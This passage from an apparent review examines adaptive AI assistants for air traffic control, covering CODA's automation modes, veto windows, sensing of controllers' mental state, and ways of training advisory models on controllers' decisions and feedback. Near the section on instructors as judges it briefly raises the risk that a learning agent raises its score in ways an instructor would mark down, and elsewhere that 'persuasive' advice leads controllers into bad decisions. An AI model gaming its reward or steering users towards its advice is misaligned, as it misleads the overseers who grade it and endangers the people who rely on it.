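Because the highest score determines the mode, mental state can trigger a change by itself. On a quiet night, traffic and task load might both score 1.0 while a tired controller's mental state scores 3.0. With the invented settings, CODA would be in Proactive-Strong within two minutes. But Veyrié and colleagues write that mental state supports a move to a higher mode when traffic or task load also indicates demand, and in this example neither does.

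The difference matters because the controller on this quiet night has very little to do. CODA would take away some of the few tasks that keep her involved, which could leave her further out of the loop. One remedy would be to count mental state only once traffic or task load has reached, say, 2.0, which would fit the supporting role the designers describe.

The other inconsistency is in what CODA does without reliable mental-state data. In one passage, Veyrié and colleagues let it rise as far as Proactive-Light, or stay in Manual if the provider prefers. In their list of mode changes, however, CODA returns from Proactive-Light to Manual if the data become unavailable or unreliable.

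The two rules conflict if they are applied literally to the loose sensor. Heavy traffic would move CODA up to Proactive-Light after a minute, the missing data would send it back to Manual, and a minute later the cycle would start again. The thresholds and minimum times are meant to prevent this rapid switching. The rules could instead mean that CODA drops back only once, when the signal fails. But a controller in Proactive-Strong could then lose two levels of help during a traffic peak because an electrode had slipped.

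Staying in Proactive-Light seems better, because CODA does nothing in that mode without the controller's approval. A provider would have to settle this before using the rules.

The designers have two ways to look for such problems. Six values with three levels each give 3⁶, or 729, possible situations, too many to review one by one. The team trained a decision tree that sorts them using at most four questions in a row, so it has at most 16 rules. Safety staff can read these rules and remove any that look dangerous.

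The team also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether CODA should increase automation, reduce it or leave it unchanged in particular situations. The sample is too small to cover all 729 situations, and Veyrié and colleagues treat it as preliminary. Asking more controllers about a tired controller on a quiet night would still be worthwhile, because the traffic alone doesn't make the right choice obvious.

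### What the workshops changed

In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues drew the project's early strategies from the literature and interviews with operational experts. Veyrié and colleagues then took the design to three workshops at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

| Workshop | Expert controllers | Other participants | What they looked at |
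|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, 3 hours | 4 | 3 student controllers | Tasks to support, first sketches |
| July 2024, 2 hours | 2 | 2 data-visualisation students | Mock-ups and first screens |
| October 2024, 2 hours | 2 | None | Final prototype |

Experts took part eight times in total, and all were instructors at the school with more than 15 years' experience. Researchers led the sessions, took notes and decided which comments to act on. A single remark could change the design if it concerned safety. This is sensible when the aim is to find faults, but it also means that some of the most specific requirements come from two people.

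One of these is the length of the veto window. The prototype gave controllers 5 seconds to stop CODA from taking a task. The experts at the last workshop thought this was much too short and said "10 is better, 15 even better".

They were probably right. MUFASA's controllers took about 5 to 6 seconds on average to answer an advisory, so many of them would have missed a 5-second window. A clearance and its readback take about 15 seconds on the rough timings used earlier, so a controller who had just started speaking to a pilot could miss a window of 5 or even 10 seconds without looking at the notice.

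A longer window also has a drawback. If CODA announced a new task every 10 seconds and each window lasted 15 seconds, the controller would have one or two windows open at any time and might spend the traffic peak answering them. Grouping similar tasks, which the prototype allows, would help.

### Taking a task back

The experts also wanted to be able to take a task back after the veto window had closed, as long as CODA had not started on it. Veyrié and colleagues adopted this idea. The controller can reclaim a task until the commit point, after which she can correct the action but not cancel it.

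Suppose, again with invented times, that at 14:00:00 CODA announces that it will handle a transponder code change. The controller can veto this until 14:00:15. She misses the deadline because she is talking to another aircraft, but CODA won't start the task until 14:01:00. If she reclaims it at 14:00:40, the card moves back to her side, CODA cancels the pending action and the system records the change.

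At 14:01:10 it is too late for the controller to cancel. She can still take over responsibility for the task, but if the new code is wrong, she has to correct it through the normal procedure.

The length of the veto window matters less when the commit point is late. In this example, the controller has a minute to stop the action, even if they don't veto it in the first 15 seconds. If CODA started work as soon as the veto window closed, the right to reclaim would add nothing. A provider should therefore consider the total time between the notice and the commit point, as well as the length of the window.

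For some actions, the commit point cannot be very late. Once a pilot has begun to follow an instruction, the controller has to issue another to undo it. This is a further reason to limit the assistant to tasks she can correct without rushing.

### Notice of mode changes, and what to show

Controllers plan several minutes ahead, so a change of mode can disrupt a plan even if every task is still easy to reclaim. The experts in the last workshop asked for a coloured time bar showing the modes over the past and next 5 or 6 minutes, and one said that "three minutes becomes uncomfortable".

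A five-minute preview is reliable only if the prediction behind it is accurate. If an aircraft arrives early or a storm moves, CODA will have to either break its announced schedule or stay in the wrong mode for a while. It also cannot give five minutes' notice of a failed sensor, so under the stricter version of the fallback rule, the most abrupt loss of help would come without warning.

The experts wanted very little information about their own mental state. Showing the word "FATIGUE" when needed was enough, and they were happy to look up the details themselves. A constantly changing estimate could make a controller watch herself instead of the traffic. The final prototype still has a small triangle showing current and predicted traffic, task load and mental state. Showing mental state only after a click would be closer to what the experts asked for.

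They also disliked a separate column for tasks that belonged to nobody, so the team removed it. A task awaiting approval now sits between the controller's column and CODA's, so she can see where it may go. They asked for CODA's information to appear on the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything the assistant had changed.

That symbol could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in which a controller sees a changed value and assumes that she or her colleague entered it. But if CODA's information blends in with the rest of the radar picture, she may also trust it as much as a certified tool. The prototype kept CODA on its own display because that was easier to build, and Veyrié and colleagues do not recommend this as the final arrangement. Although a separate screen makes it clear what comes from the assistant, it gives controllers another display to check.

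### The Madrid simulation

CODA's main test took place in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Four controllers from IFATCA handled simulated en-route traffic and spoke to people playing the pilots. Traffic grew steadily in one kind of scenario, gradually fell in another, and peaked sharply twice in a third. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the results.

For technical reasons, the team tested a simpler prototype instead of the three-mode rule for routine tasks. The prototype assigned whole flights either to the controller or to an AI assistant. At the lower of its two levels of autonomy, the controller approved each assignment. At the higher level, the system assigned selected flights automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the flights that the AI was managing.

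Handing over a flight is a bigger step than handing over a transponder code. Bonelli's example, an overflying aircraft that has nothing to do with the rest of the traffic, would be a fairly safe choice. Even so, the simulation cannot show whether controllers would manage well with the task boundary, veto times or commit points in Veyrié and colleagues' design.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
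| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts during peak traffic | Reduced |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly improved |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |
| Number of flights handled | No measurable effect |

The workload result is the most informative because the system was mainly meant to relieve busy controllers. Bonelli attributes the unchanged workload to the time controllers needed to learn the system and to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. More practice might solve the first problem, but the second could persist because a controller who remains responsible for a flight has good reason to monitor it.

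CODA's (2025) summary of the project's final validation report, D6.3, however, lists workload, stress and fatigue among the things that improved. The report also covers a concept workshop and a small simulation, so the improvement in workload may have come from one of those instead of the Madrid test. Bonelli's finding is safer to rely on for Madrid because it refers specifically to that test.

Four people are too few to establish any of the benefits. Even if all four had less stress with CODA than without it, the result would not be significant in a two-sided sign test, which counts how many people improved. If CODA had no effect, the chance of all four changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the usual 5% limit. Repeated measurements give more data, but only about the same four people.

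The participants also belonged to IFATCA, a partner in the project, so they may have known more about the system's aims than a typical controller would. But they were not necessarily inclined to favour it, because IFATCA has criticised AI tools that take authority from controllers.

Bonelli expects CODA to allow higher capacity, although the test showed no measurable effect on the number of flights. According to CODA, the work brought the system to technology readiness level 2, which on the usual nine-level scale means that developers have formulated a concept. Planning staffing or traffic limits around the system would be premature.

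### Giving tasks back to keep controllers alert

CODA takes work away from a controller in difficulty. The system in MINIMA, an earlier European project, instead handed tasks back when the controller's vigilance fell. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*.

This appears to be the experiment with fourteen Italian controllers that Sebastiani and colleagues also analysed. The software planned the arrivals and issued most of the commands, and conflicts were rare. In one run the automation stayed at its highest setting. In the other, the system measured the controller's vigilance with EEG and eye-tracking. When vigilance dropped, it switched to a lower setting in which the controller had to do more by hand, such as accepting each arriving aircraft.

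Di Flumeri and colleagues conclude that long periods of high automation reduced vigilance and that the adaptive system counteracted this by keeping controllers more involved. They found support in brain activity, eye movements, performance and the controllers' own ratings. However, vigilance also fell during the adaptive run in Sebastiani and colleagues' analysis, so handing tasks back may have slowed the decline but evidently did not stop it.

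The brain and eye measurements are also hard to interpret, because people who have to click on aircraft move their eyes more and probably produce readings that suggest alertness, whether or not they understand the traffic better. The scenarios had so few conflicts that controllers had little chance to show they would notice one sooner.

MINIMA and CODA address different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. Controllers need less work when they are overloaded but may need more when they have too little to do. Di Flumeri (2021) also describes a test in which the system responded to high workload, with twelve student controllers working through 15-minute scenarios.

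CODA's single mental-state index makes it hard to tell an overloaded controller from a bored one. Stress and workload, which tend to rise when a controller is busy, increase the index, but so do drowsiness and low vigilance, which can come from boredom. CODA's only response to a higher index is more automation. For a tired controller on a quiet night, MINIMA's approach of returning some tasks to her looks more promising, unless she is so tired that a colleague needs to replace her.

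### DEMA: controllers choose what to delegate

Swedish researchers instead let controllers suggest what an assistant should do. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two people tried two versions of an assistant called DEMA in a simulator. A small group then discussed both versions and designed a third. The group included controllers with 25 and 35 years of experience and a person who had trained as a controller but never worked as one.

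In the first version, DEMA contacted the controller of a neighbouring sector to coordinate a route near the boundary. The group considered this workable but thought DEMA displayed too much information about traffic in the other sector.

In the second, DEMA requested control of one flight to resolve its conflicts with three others. The group saw this as a problem because the flights depended on each other. If the pilot of one of the other three asked for a new route, DEMA's plan might no longer work, and the group didn't know how DEMA would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if DEMA handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones.

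For the third version, the group chose a flight from Norway to Poland across Sweden. The crew wants a more direct route but first has to pass a restricted area, and the wait can last up to 30 minutes. Soon after take-off, the controller tells DEMA to detect when the direct route no longer crosses the area. At that point, DEMA notifies her and opens the conflict probe, and she spends about 10 seconds checking for other traffic before she clears the turn.

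This saves her from repeatedly checking the same flight for half an hour, and she still decides about conflicts. The group trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. CODA has a similar limit, since it may support a direct route to shorten a flight only if the route is free of conflicts. Both groups were very small, but they arrived at this limit separately, so it is a reasonable starting point for other designers.

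DEMA's third version is adaptable rather than adaptive. The controller starts the handover, so it cannot surprise her, and DEMA needs no information about her mental state. But she has to think of delegating before she gets busy, so this version suits a task she can foresee 30 minutes ahead better than a sudden rush of aircraft.

Every dialogue in the first two versions had a timer, and DEMA took a default action if the controller did not respond. Choosing the default has much the same effect as choosing between Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong. If a question about a new route goes unanswered, keeping the aircraft on its current route would usually be the safer default, provided the current route is free of conflicts.

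### JARVIS: advice on conflicts

JARVIS is developing an air traffic control assistant that recommends ways to resolve conflicts, one of the tasks that CODA leaves to the controller. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a three-day test in Toulouse with eight licensed en-route controllers, all with more than ten years' experience.

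The controllers used a conflict-detection tool on its own, with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. SESAR considered it too early to release even provisional results.

Comparing the two kinds of advice should be useful because it could show whether learning from controllers' decisions adds anything to rules written by experts. As described, though, the comparison tests only recommendations, so a provider could not use it to judge whether controllers could safely let the assistant begin a resolution and rely on a veto. Controllers usually have much less time to veto a conflict resolution than a transponder code.

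### Errors in reading mental state

An adaptive system can respond to traffic events, the controller's performance or the controller's physiological signals. Di Flumeri and colleagues favour physiological signals, partly because performance may fall only after the controller is already in difficulty, and because a controller who is supervising and rarely acts gives the system little performance to measure.

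Some of the evidence for measuring controllers' workload by EEG is encouraging. Di Flumeri reports that, in a realistic 45-minute scenario, an EEG workload index correlated at 0.86 with controllers' own ratings and at 0.80 with experts' ratings. Judging by the published p-values, however, these correlations rest on only about a dozen data points. A scenario with three planned levels of workload is also an easier test than an ordinary shift, where workload may vary less and the controller may have slept badly or be worried about something at home.

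Other states are harder to detect. Many researchers associate drowsiness with more alpha activity in the brain, but Di Flumeri and colleagues also cite a study that found more of it in alert people than in drowsy ones. Veyrié and colleagues warn that factors unrelated to mental state can change heart rate and similar signals, that studies disagree about some effects, and that some signals change only after a delay.

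CODA also has to predict the controller's state. Bonelli reports that in Madrid the EEG assessed all four states reliably in real time. However, Bonelli also reports that the predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than those of workload and fatigue, and tended to stay the same. Under the invented weights, the prediction makes up 60% of the score. If the prediction were stuck at low, a controller whose current state was high would score only 1.8, and her mental state could never switch on help. If it were stuck at high, a perfectly alert controller would score 2.2, enough to turn on Proactive-Light and keep it on.

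As with conflict alerts, most of the warnings from even a fairly good sensor could be false. Suppose a controller needs support during 5 out of 100 hours, and the sensor flags 80% of those hours but also 10% of the others. It would flag 4 hours correctly and 9.5 wrongly, so about 70% of its warnings would be false.

The harm from a false reading depends on what the system does next. A false warning in CODA's Proactive-Light mode produces an unnecessary request for approval. In Proactive-Strong, the controller loses a task she was ready to do. In a system like MINIMA's, a false reading of low vigilance could give a busy controller more to do, which may be the worst mistake of the three. CODA's confidence check helps when the system detects that its signal is poor, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong reading.

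### Who sees the data

A fatigue warning on the controller's own screen is fairly private, but the experts at the last CODA workshop also suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. The supervisor could open another sector or send a replacement, which would help far more than taking over a few routine tasks. But with the invented sensor above, seven out of ten of these alerts would be about a controller who was coping well.

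Veyrié and colleagues want CODA to record which index crossed which threshold, so that investigators can later work out why the mode changed. If the mental-state index triggered the change, the log also records that the controller was tired or under strain at that minute. The researchers stress that the index is not a judgement of the controller's fitness for duty, but a manager or a court might read it as one after a loss of separation.

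A controller who worries about this may try to avoid the sensors. CODA's rules would let her, since the mental-state index is optional, but she would then never get Proactive-Strong. Her employer could truthfully call the monitoring voluntary while giving less help to controllers who refused it.

CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant* lists the project's plans for collecting, sharing and keeping research data. A provider would need different rules for daily use, because people who volunteer for a week in a simulator can leave, while controllers have to go back to work under the same managers. It could keep readings at the workstation, delete them after the shift, and let investigators see only the mode changes. This would protect the controller but make it harder to find out whether the sensor had been wrong.

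## How controllers' choices and judgements are fed back into the system

When a controller changes a recommended 15-degree turn to 20 degrees, the system logs the change, which shows a little about what she wanted. Developers can use thousands of such records to adjust the system. They can also learn from solutions that controllers worked out without advice, from ratings, and from instructors who watch the system. However, most of these records show what a controller did but not why.

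### What each kind of feedback records

| Feedback | What developers record | What it can teach | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The traffic, and the clearance a controller gave without advice | Which solutions controllers choose | It contains mistakes and habits as well as skill |
| Edits to advice | The advisory, and the clearance she gave instead | How far the advice was from what she wanted | She may stay closer to the advice than she would have been unaided |
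| Rejections | The advisory, and the fact that she refused it | That she had some objection | The objection itself is missing |
| Ratings | A score for one advisory or a whole session | How much controllers liked the advice | One number mixes safety, style and convenience |
| Instructors' assessments | Grades and written comments | Poor technique that happened to cause no incident | They cover few sessions, and instructors differ |
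| Safety reports | An account of an incident or near miss | Rare failures that nobody thought to test | They cover only what people noticed and were willing to report |

Developers can usually learn more from an edit than from a rejection. If a controller adds 5 degrees to a recommended turn, they can calculate the separation she was aiming for. But if she rejects the turn and moves another aircraft, they know only that she wanted or needed to do something else.

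Safety reports are few, but they may be the only record of an important failure. Controllers need to feel safe to file them, which is why Kirwan worries about the effect of prosecutions. The reports also depend on somebody acting on them. Controllers at the Washington tower had repeatedly warned the FAA before the 2025 collision.

### Imitating recorded solutions

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to do what a person did in the same situation. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes it as ordinary supervised learning applied to a sequence of decisions. For air traffic control it would work like this:

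1. Developers record each traffic situation s together with the action a* that the controller took.
2. The model predicts an action π(s) for each situation.
3. A loss function L measures how far the prediction is from what the controller did.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss, and repeats the process.

The training objective over N recorded decisions is therefore to choose θ to minimise

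(1/N) Σ L(aᵢ*, π_θ(sᵢ))

For a turn measured in degrees, the loss L could be the squared difference between the controller's turn and the model's prediction. If the controller turned an aircraft 20 degrees and the model predicted 15, the loss would be 25. This objective does not include separation between aircraft, so the model keeps them apart only to the extent that copying the controller does.

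Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, trained models to copy the decisions of eight controllers who resolved conflicts in a simulated sector of Singapore's airspace. The models worked in a chain, predicting the parts of a solution in sequence, including which aircraft to move, when to start and how far to turn. Some models were trained on one controller's decisions and others on a group's.

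Guleria also tested the models by adding random noise to the data. With up to 7.5% noise, they picked the same aircraft as the controllers more than 92.7% of the time, and their headings were off by less than 5.3 degrees on average. That is a good match, but in the earlier crossing example, turning 10 degrees instead of 15 left the aircraft just under the minimum separation. A cloned advisory therefore needs an independent separation check before a controller sees it.

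When controllers later chose between solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategy in over 70% of scenarios. This agrees with MUFASA's finding that controllers favour solutions like their own.

Cloning has a further weakness when a model makes several decisions in a row, because supervised learning assumes that examples are independent, but each action affects the next situation. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (2022), one mistake can take a cloned agent into states where its behaviour is undefined. For instance, a model that turns an aircraft too late may create a traffic situation that the recorded controllers were careful to avoid, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

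Small error rates also add up. If a model matches the controller on 95% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of matching her on 20 decisions in a row. The problem is less serious for an advisory tool, because the controller's clearances keep bringing the traffic back to situations she would have created. An agent that runs the sector has no such correction unless its supervisor steps in.

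### Personal models trained on display images

Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, tried to predict individuals' choices from pictures. Their twelve participants were university staff and students, not professional controllers, though some had taken a five-day course in air traffic control.

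Each participant completed four 20-minute runs in a simulated sector modelled on one near Amsterdam, doing each of two traffic scenarios twice. Each scenario had ten conflicts. All aircraft flew at the same level, so participants could change headings and speeds or send an aircraft directly to a waypoint, but could not make it climb or descend.

Whenever a participant gave a command, the software saved the Solution Space Diagram for that aircraft, the same display of safe and unsafe headings that MUFASA used. The researchers rotated each picture so that the aircraft pointed upwards and cut off the lower half, since aircraft rarely turn by more than 90 degrees. For each participant, they then trained three convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to pick out edges, corners and larger shapes. One network predicted the type of command, another its direction and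 the third its size.

Each network gives a probability to every option, and training minimises the cross-entropy

H(y, σ) = −Σ yᵢ log σᵢ

Here y is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others, and σ is the network's probability for each option. If the person turned an aircraft right and the network had given that option a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. With a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

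Van Rooijen and colleagues scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Simple accuracy would have overstated their performance, because if a person uses headings 95% of the time, a network that always guesses "heading" is 95% accurate without having learned anything useful.

| What the network predicted | Average score on the final run |
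|---|---|
| Direction | 0.76 |
| Size | 0.64 |
| Type of command | 0.52 |

The personal networks did better than general ones trained on a mix of everyone's data, by 0.08 on average (p = 0.02). The improvement was 0.20 for one participant, but for two others the personal networks did no better or slightly worse. This is evidence that people have individual styles a network can detect.

The result is weaker evidence that a provider should build personal models. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained each general network on no more data than a personal one. In practice, a group of twelve would supply about twelve times as much data as one person, and a general model trained on all of it might match or outperform the personal ones. The final run also repeated a scenario from the first three, so the networks were predicting responses to conflicts very similar to those in their training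 data.

Some participants planned several steps ahead, for example by steering an aircraft briefly towards a distant one to deal with a closer one. The pictures showed only the current moment, so they also left out these plans and the commands that came before. The researchers did not show participants the predictions, so they could not find out whether anyone would have accepted them as advice.

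### Rewarding an agent for resembling the controller

Reinforcement learning lets an agent try out solutions and scores each one. *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, by Tran, Pham and colleagues, bases part of the score on how closely a solution resembles a controller's.

One controller solved 500 simulated conflicts, each with five aircraft at the same speed. The program identified the two in conflict. He clicked on the route of one of them and dragged a turning point sideways, while the screen showed whether the new route was clear. The researchers used 400 of his solutions for training and kept 100 for testing.

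The agent receives 20 numbers that describe how close its aircraft will come to each of the other four, and in which direction. It proposes a turning point and receives a penalty, P:

P = λ₁ × (separation penalty) + λ₂ × ‖N − N_ATCO‖

The separation penalty is zero if the new route keeps all aircraft far enough apart, and otherwise grows exponentially for each pair that comes too close. The second term is the distance between the agent's turning point, N, and the controller's. Tran and colleagues set λ₁ at 1,000 and λ₂ at 1.5 so that safety would count for far more than closeness to the controller's turning point.

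The agent has two neural networks. The "critic" learns to predict the penalty for any proposed turning point by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the real penalties. The "actor" proposes turning points, and training shifts its proposals towards those with low predicted penalties. After enough attempts, the actor can suggest a solution to a conflict that the controller never saw.

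On the 100 test conflicts, more than 65% of the agent's solutions had a penalty below 100. Tran and colleagues describe these as close to the controller's choices, but a penalty of 100 corresponds to about 10 nautical miles between the agent's turning point and the controller's, which is twice the minimum separation. A controller might well regard two such routes as different solutions. The remaining solutions may still have been safe, since the researchers say an unsafe one would have a penalty of at least 1,000.

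This method improves on plain cloning because the agent receives a large penalty for a solution that copies the controller but fails to separate the aircraft. However, the score does not include a reward for shorter routes, so the agent is penalized for differing from the controller even when its solution is safe and saves 5 miles.

### Why inconsistent controllers limit a personal model

Tran and colleagues assumed that their controller used a consistent strategy and called for research on whether controllers do. The Swedish study described earlier suggests that many don't, at least in the details, since only three of its fourteen participants always turned the same aircraft to the right in the same conflict.

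Controllers' inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their decisions. If a controller faces the same situation ten times and turns the aircraft right seven times and left three times, a model does best by always predicting "right", which is correct 70% of the time. More recordings would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not raise the model's accuracy.

A badly chosen training objective can cause a worse error. Suppose that in the crossing example a controller turns the eastbound aircraft 15 degrees right half the time, to pass behind the other, and 15 degrees left half the time, to pass in front. Either turn leaves 7.4 miles between them. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average, which is no turn, and the aircraft will collide. Van Rooijen's networks avoid this by choosing between options rather than averaging them, and Tran's agent avoids it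 because flying straight would incur the separation penalty.

Van Rooijen and colleagues found that their networks predicted consistent people better. The correlation between consistency and prediction score was 0.75, though with only twelve people. They measured consistency by how often a person used their most-used command. Someone who sensibly turns right in one kind of conflict and left in another would therefore score much lower than someone who always turns right, despite being just as predictable.

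Some of a controller's choices may look random only because the system did not record the reasons for them. For example, a controller who usually turns aircraft right in a given situation might turn one left because the next sector phoned to ask for it on that side. Her choice would make sense if the system had recorded the call. Developers need to know whether her choices really are inconsistent or whether her reasons are missing from the data, because better data can help only in the second case.

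*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes how Regtuit and colleagues handled real variation in a controller's choices. They used clustering, which groups similar solutions, to separate the controller's main strategy from occasional departures. This worked on data from a controller whom they had told to switch between three set strategies, but everyday inconsistency is probably less orderly.

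Experience may also help, since the survey cites studies in which more experienced controllers were more consistent. In one comparison, a very consistent controller accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own, while a colleague with less radar experience sometimes adopted the other's solutions because they seemed more efficient. If this pattern holds for more than two people, personal models would be most accurate for the controllers who are hardest to persuade to accept a better solution.

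### Copying the controller or improving on her

The survey covers sixteen studies published between 2015 and 2024, and most of the models it describes are still far from ready for use in a working sector. They learned from isolated, artificial conflicts and generally offer a fixed solution even though the conflict keeps changing. Several leave out level changes, which some studies found controllers use most often to resolve conflicts. Training models of just two controllers took over 570 conflicts, and those models could predict only heading changes.

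On efficiency, the survey describes a trade-off. Advice that copies a controller can be no more efficient than she is, while advice that ignores her preferences may save no fuel or time because she rejects it. Guleria and colleagues tried a compromise. They generated several solutions between the controller's usual one and the quickest, and gave each a combined score that can be written as

score = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

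The balancing factor, w, sets how much weight the system gives to conformance with the controller's usual choices relative to efficiency. In an invented example, a controller's usual 20-degree turn scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, while a 15-degree turn scores 0.7 and 0.8. The system recommends the 15-degree turn when w is 0.5 (0.75 against 0.70) and the 20-degree turn when w is 0.8 (0.88 against 0.72).

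Controllers preferred the advice that matched their own behaviour, followed closely by the balanced advice, with the most efficient advice last. If the balanced advice is almost as popular and noticeably quicker, it is probably the better choice for a provider. But neither score includes safety margins, so every candidate must meet a fixed separation requirement before the system compares them.

The survey concludes that personalisation helps acceptance, a more favourable conclusion than MAHALO's mixed results justify. The survey also warns developers against systems so "persuasive" that controllers follow them into bad decisions, a risk it notes that research on air traffic control has largely neglected. A model trained to produce advice that controllers accept clearly carries this risk.

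### Instructors as judges

Project Bluebird has tried a slower kind of feedback, in which instructors judge an agent as they would a trainee. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports two rounds of tests, in January and August 2025.

NATS teaches trainees the basics of en-route control in a five-month course, with about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The Bluebird team rebuilt these exercises in its own simulator. Developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the team kept the final ones hidden from the agents, as the college does with trainees.

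For the test, each agent ran three hidden exercises of 30 minutes while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each exercise and graded every competency on four levels, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered all the reports together and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor can forgive a small isolated error but may fail a candidate who repeats one. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area.

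The test covered four of the course's six competencies and left out communication and human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

| Agent and round | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | Nothing | All four areas |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

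Neither agent passed, because both failed on safety. They did not *ensure* separation, which in this course means that the aircraft must stay safe even if the controller gives no further instructions. However, neither agent let two aircraft lose separation in the runs the assessor commented on.

Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that will cross its path. A trainee should clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allow the rest of the climb once they have passed. An agent might clear it all the way up because it predicts that the two will miss each other by 8 miles. The aircraft will pass safely if the prediction is right, but they may collide if the climb is slow and the radio fails. Both agents would have scored full marks on a count of lost separations, so the developers needed the instructors' judgement to identify this risk.

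Hawk's developers used such comments to revise it. In January, the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed the levels agreed with the next sector and that Hawk's plans were short-term. The developers changed its rules to give priority to exit levels, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level. Because Hawk follows written rules, the developers had to read the comments and edit the logic themselves. The team now wants to turn expert feedback into numerical goals for a learning agent. This would be faster, but the agent could raise its score in ways that an instructor would mark down.

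The improvement may somewhat overstate Hawk's progress, because the August test probably used the same three exercises and the developers had already read about Hawk's mistakes in them. New exercises would better show whether Hawk had become a better controller or had only improved on those three.

At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. They agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.59 between two instructors' grades, and were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people. That is far better than chance, but a single instructor's grade would still be a noisy signal for training a model, which is a good reason for the written reports and the separate assessor.

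Even a pass would not show that an agent was ready for work. The course is the first stage of training, and trainees who pass it still need much more training before they control real traffic. The three exercises last 90 minutes in total, too short to reveal a fault that appears once a month. The simulator can switch wind off if an agent cannot handle it. The agents also worked alone, so the test does not show whether a controller could understand, correct or take over from them.

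Another difficulty with using an exam designed for people is that it does not test ordinary common sense, such as noticing that a pilot sounds confused. Examiners leave this out because nearly every trainee has it, and the college can assume that a trainee who handles Medway well does too, but an agent could earn the same grades without it.

### What an override means

Controllers would produce far more feedback in their daily work than instructors could, mostly by accepting or overriding advice. An override may mean that the advice was bad, but it may also mean several other things.

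In one example, two airliners are converging at flight level 350. The system recommends descending the northbound one to flight level 340, but the controller rejects this and turns the other aircraft.

| Why she rejected the descent | What the developers should change |
|---|---|
| It was unsafe, because a third aircraft was crossing at flight level 340 | The check for other traffic |
| It was unwelcome, because she prefers turns in this situation | Perhaps nothing, or the order in which the system offers solutions |
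| It was late, because she had already begun to give the turn | When the system gives its advice, not the advice itself |
| It was overtaken by a fact, because a pilot had just reported severe turbulence at that level | The information that reaches the system |

If the log contains only "rejected", a learning program will probably treat all four rejections alike and recommend fewer descents. That would be wrong for the late advisory, which was a good solution at the wrong time, and for the one rejected because of turbulence, which will be gone tomorrow. For the unsafe advisory, recommending fewer descents would make the dangerous error rarer without fixing its cause.

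Developers can work out afterwards why controllers rejected some advisories. They can replay a rejected descent in a simulator to see whether it would have caused another conflict, and they can compare the time of the advisory with the time when the controller began to speak to see whether it came too late. But only the controller can tell them whether an advisory was rejected because it was unwelcome or because of something missing from the system's data, such as turbulence. In both cases the advisory arrived in time and works in the simulator, which lacks the same data.

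The system needs to have the controller explain why she rejected an advisory, preferably after she has resolved the conflict. It could save the rejected advisories and let her choose a reason for each when traffic eases, or write a few words of her own if none fits. She will have forgotten some of her reasons by then, so a few well-explained overrides may be more informative than a complete log with hurried explanations.

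A controller's reasons for rejecting advice may also depend on who reads them. If a manager or a court could see the record, "unsafe" is easier to give as a reason than "I prefer turns", particularly if the aircraft later came close together. Developers reading the log would then overestimate how often the advice was dangerous. Keeping this feedback separate from any assessment of the controller would make it more honest.

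Overrides are easier to use as feedback when the system's decisions have identifiable parts. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard so that each clearance is linked to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belongs to. If controllers kept rejecting clearances from one manoeuvre, the developers could review that manoeuvre alone. Retraining a neural network on the same rejections could change its advice in situations that nobody had complained about.

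### Acceptance, and how habits become entrenched

An acceptance is just as hard to interpret, because the controller may have checked the advice and agreed with it, thought it was good enough, or clicked because she was busy. Since MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic, a system that learns from acceptances may get the most positive feedback when controllers are checking its advice least.

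The earlier example of 1,000 advisories, 50 of them wrong, shows how poor these labels can be. The controller who accepts everything labels all 50 errors as good advice, and a model trained on her responses would learn to repeat them. The controller who checks the advisories still labels 20 errors as good advice, and more than half of the 68 advisories she rejects are sound.

Combining the two controllers' responses would not solve the problem, because they disagree on 68 advisories and a simple vote count does not reflect that one controller was checking them. When a controller relies too much on the system and accepts a wrong advisory, that error enters the training data, and the retrained system repeats it with more confidence.

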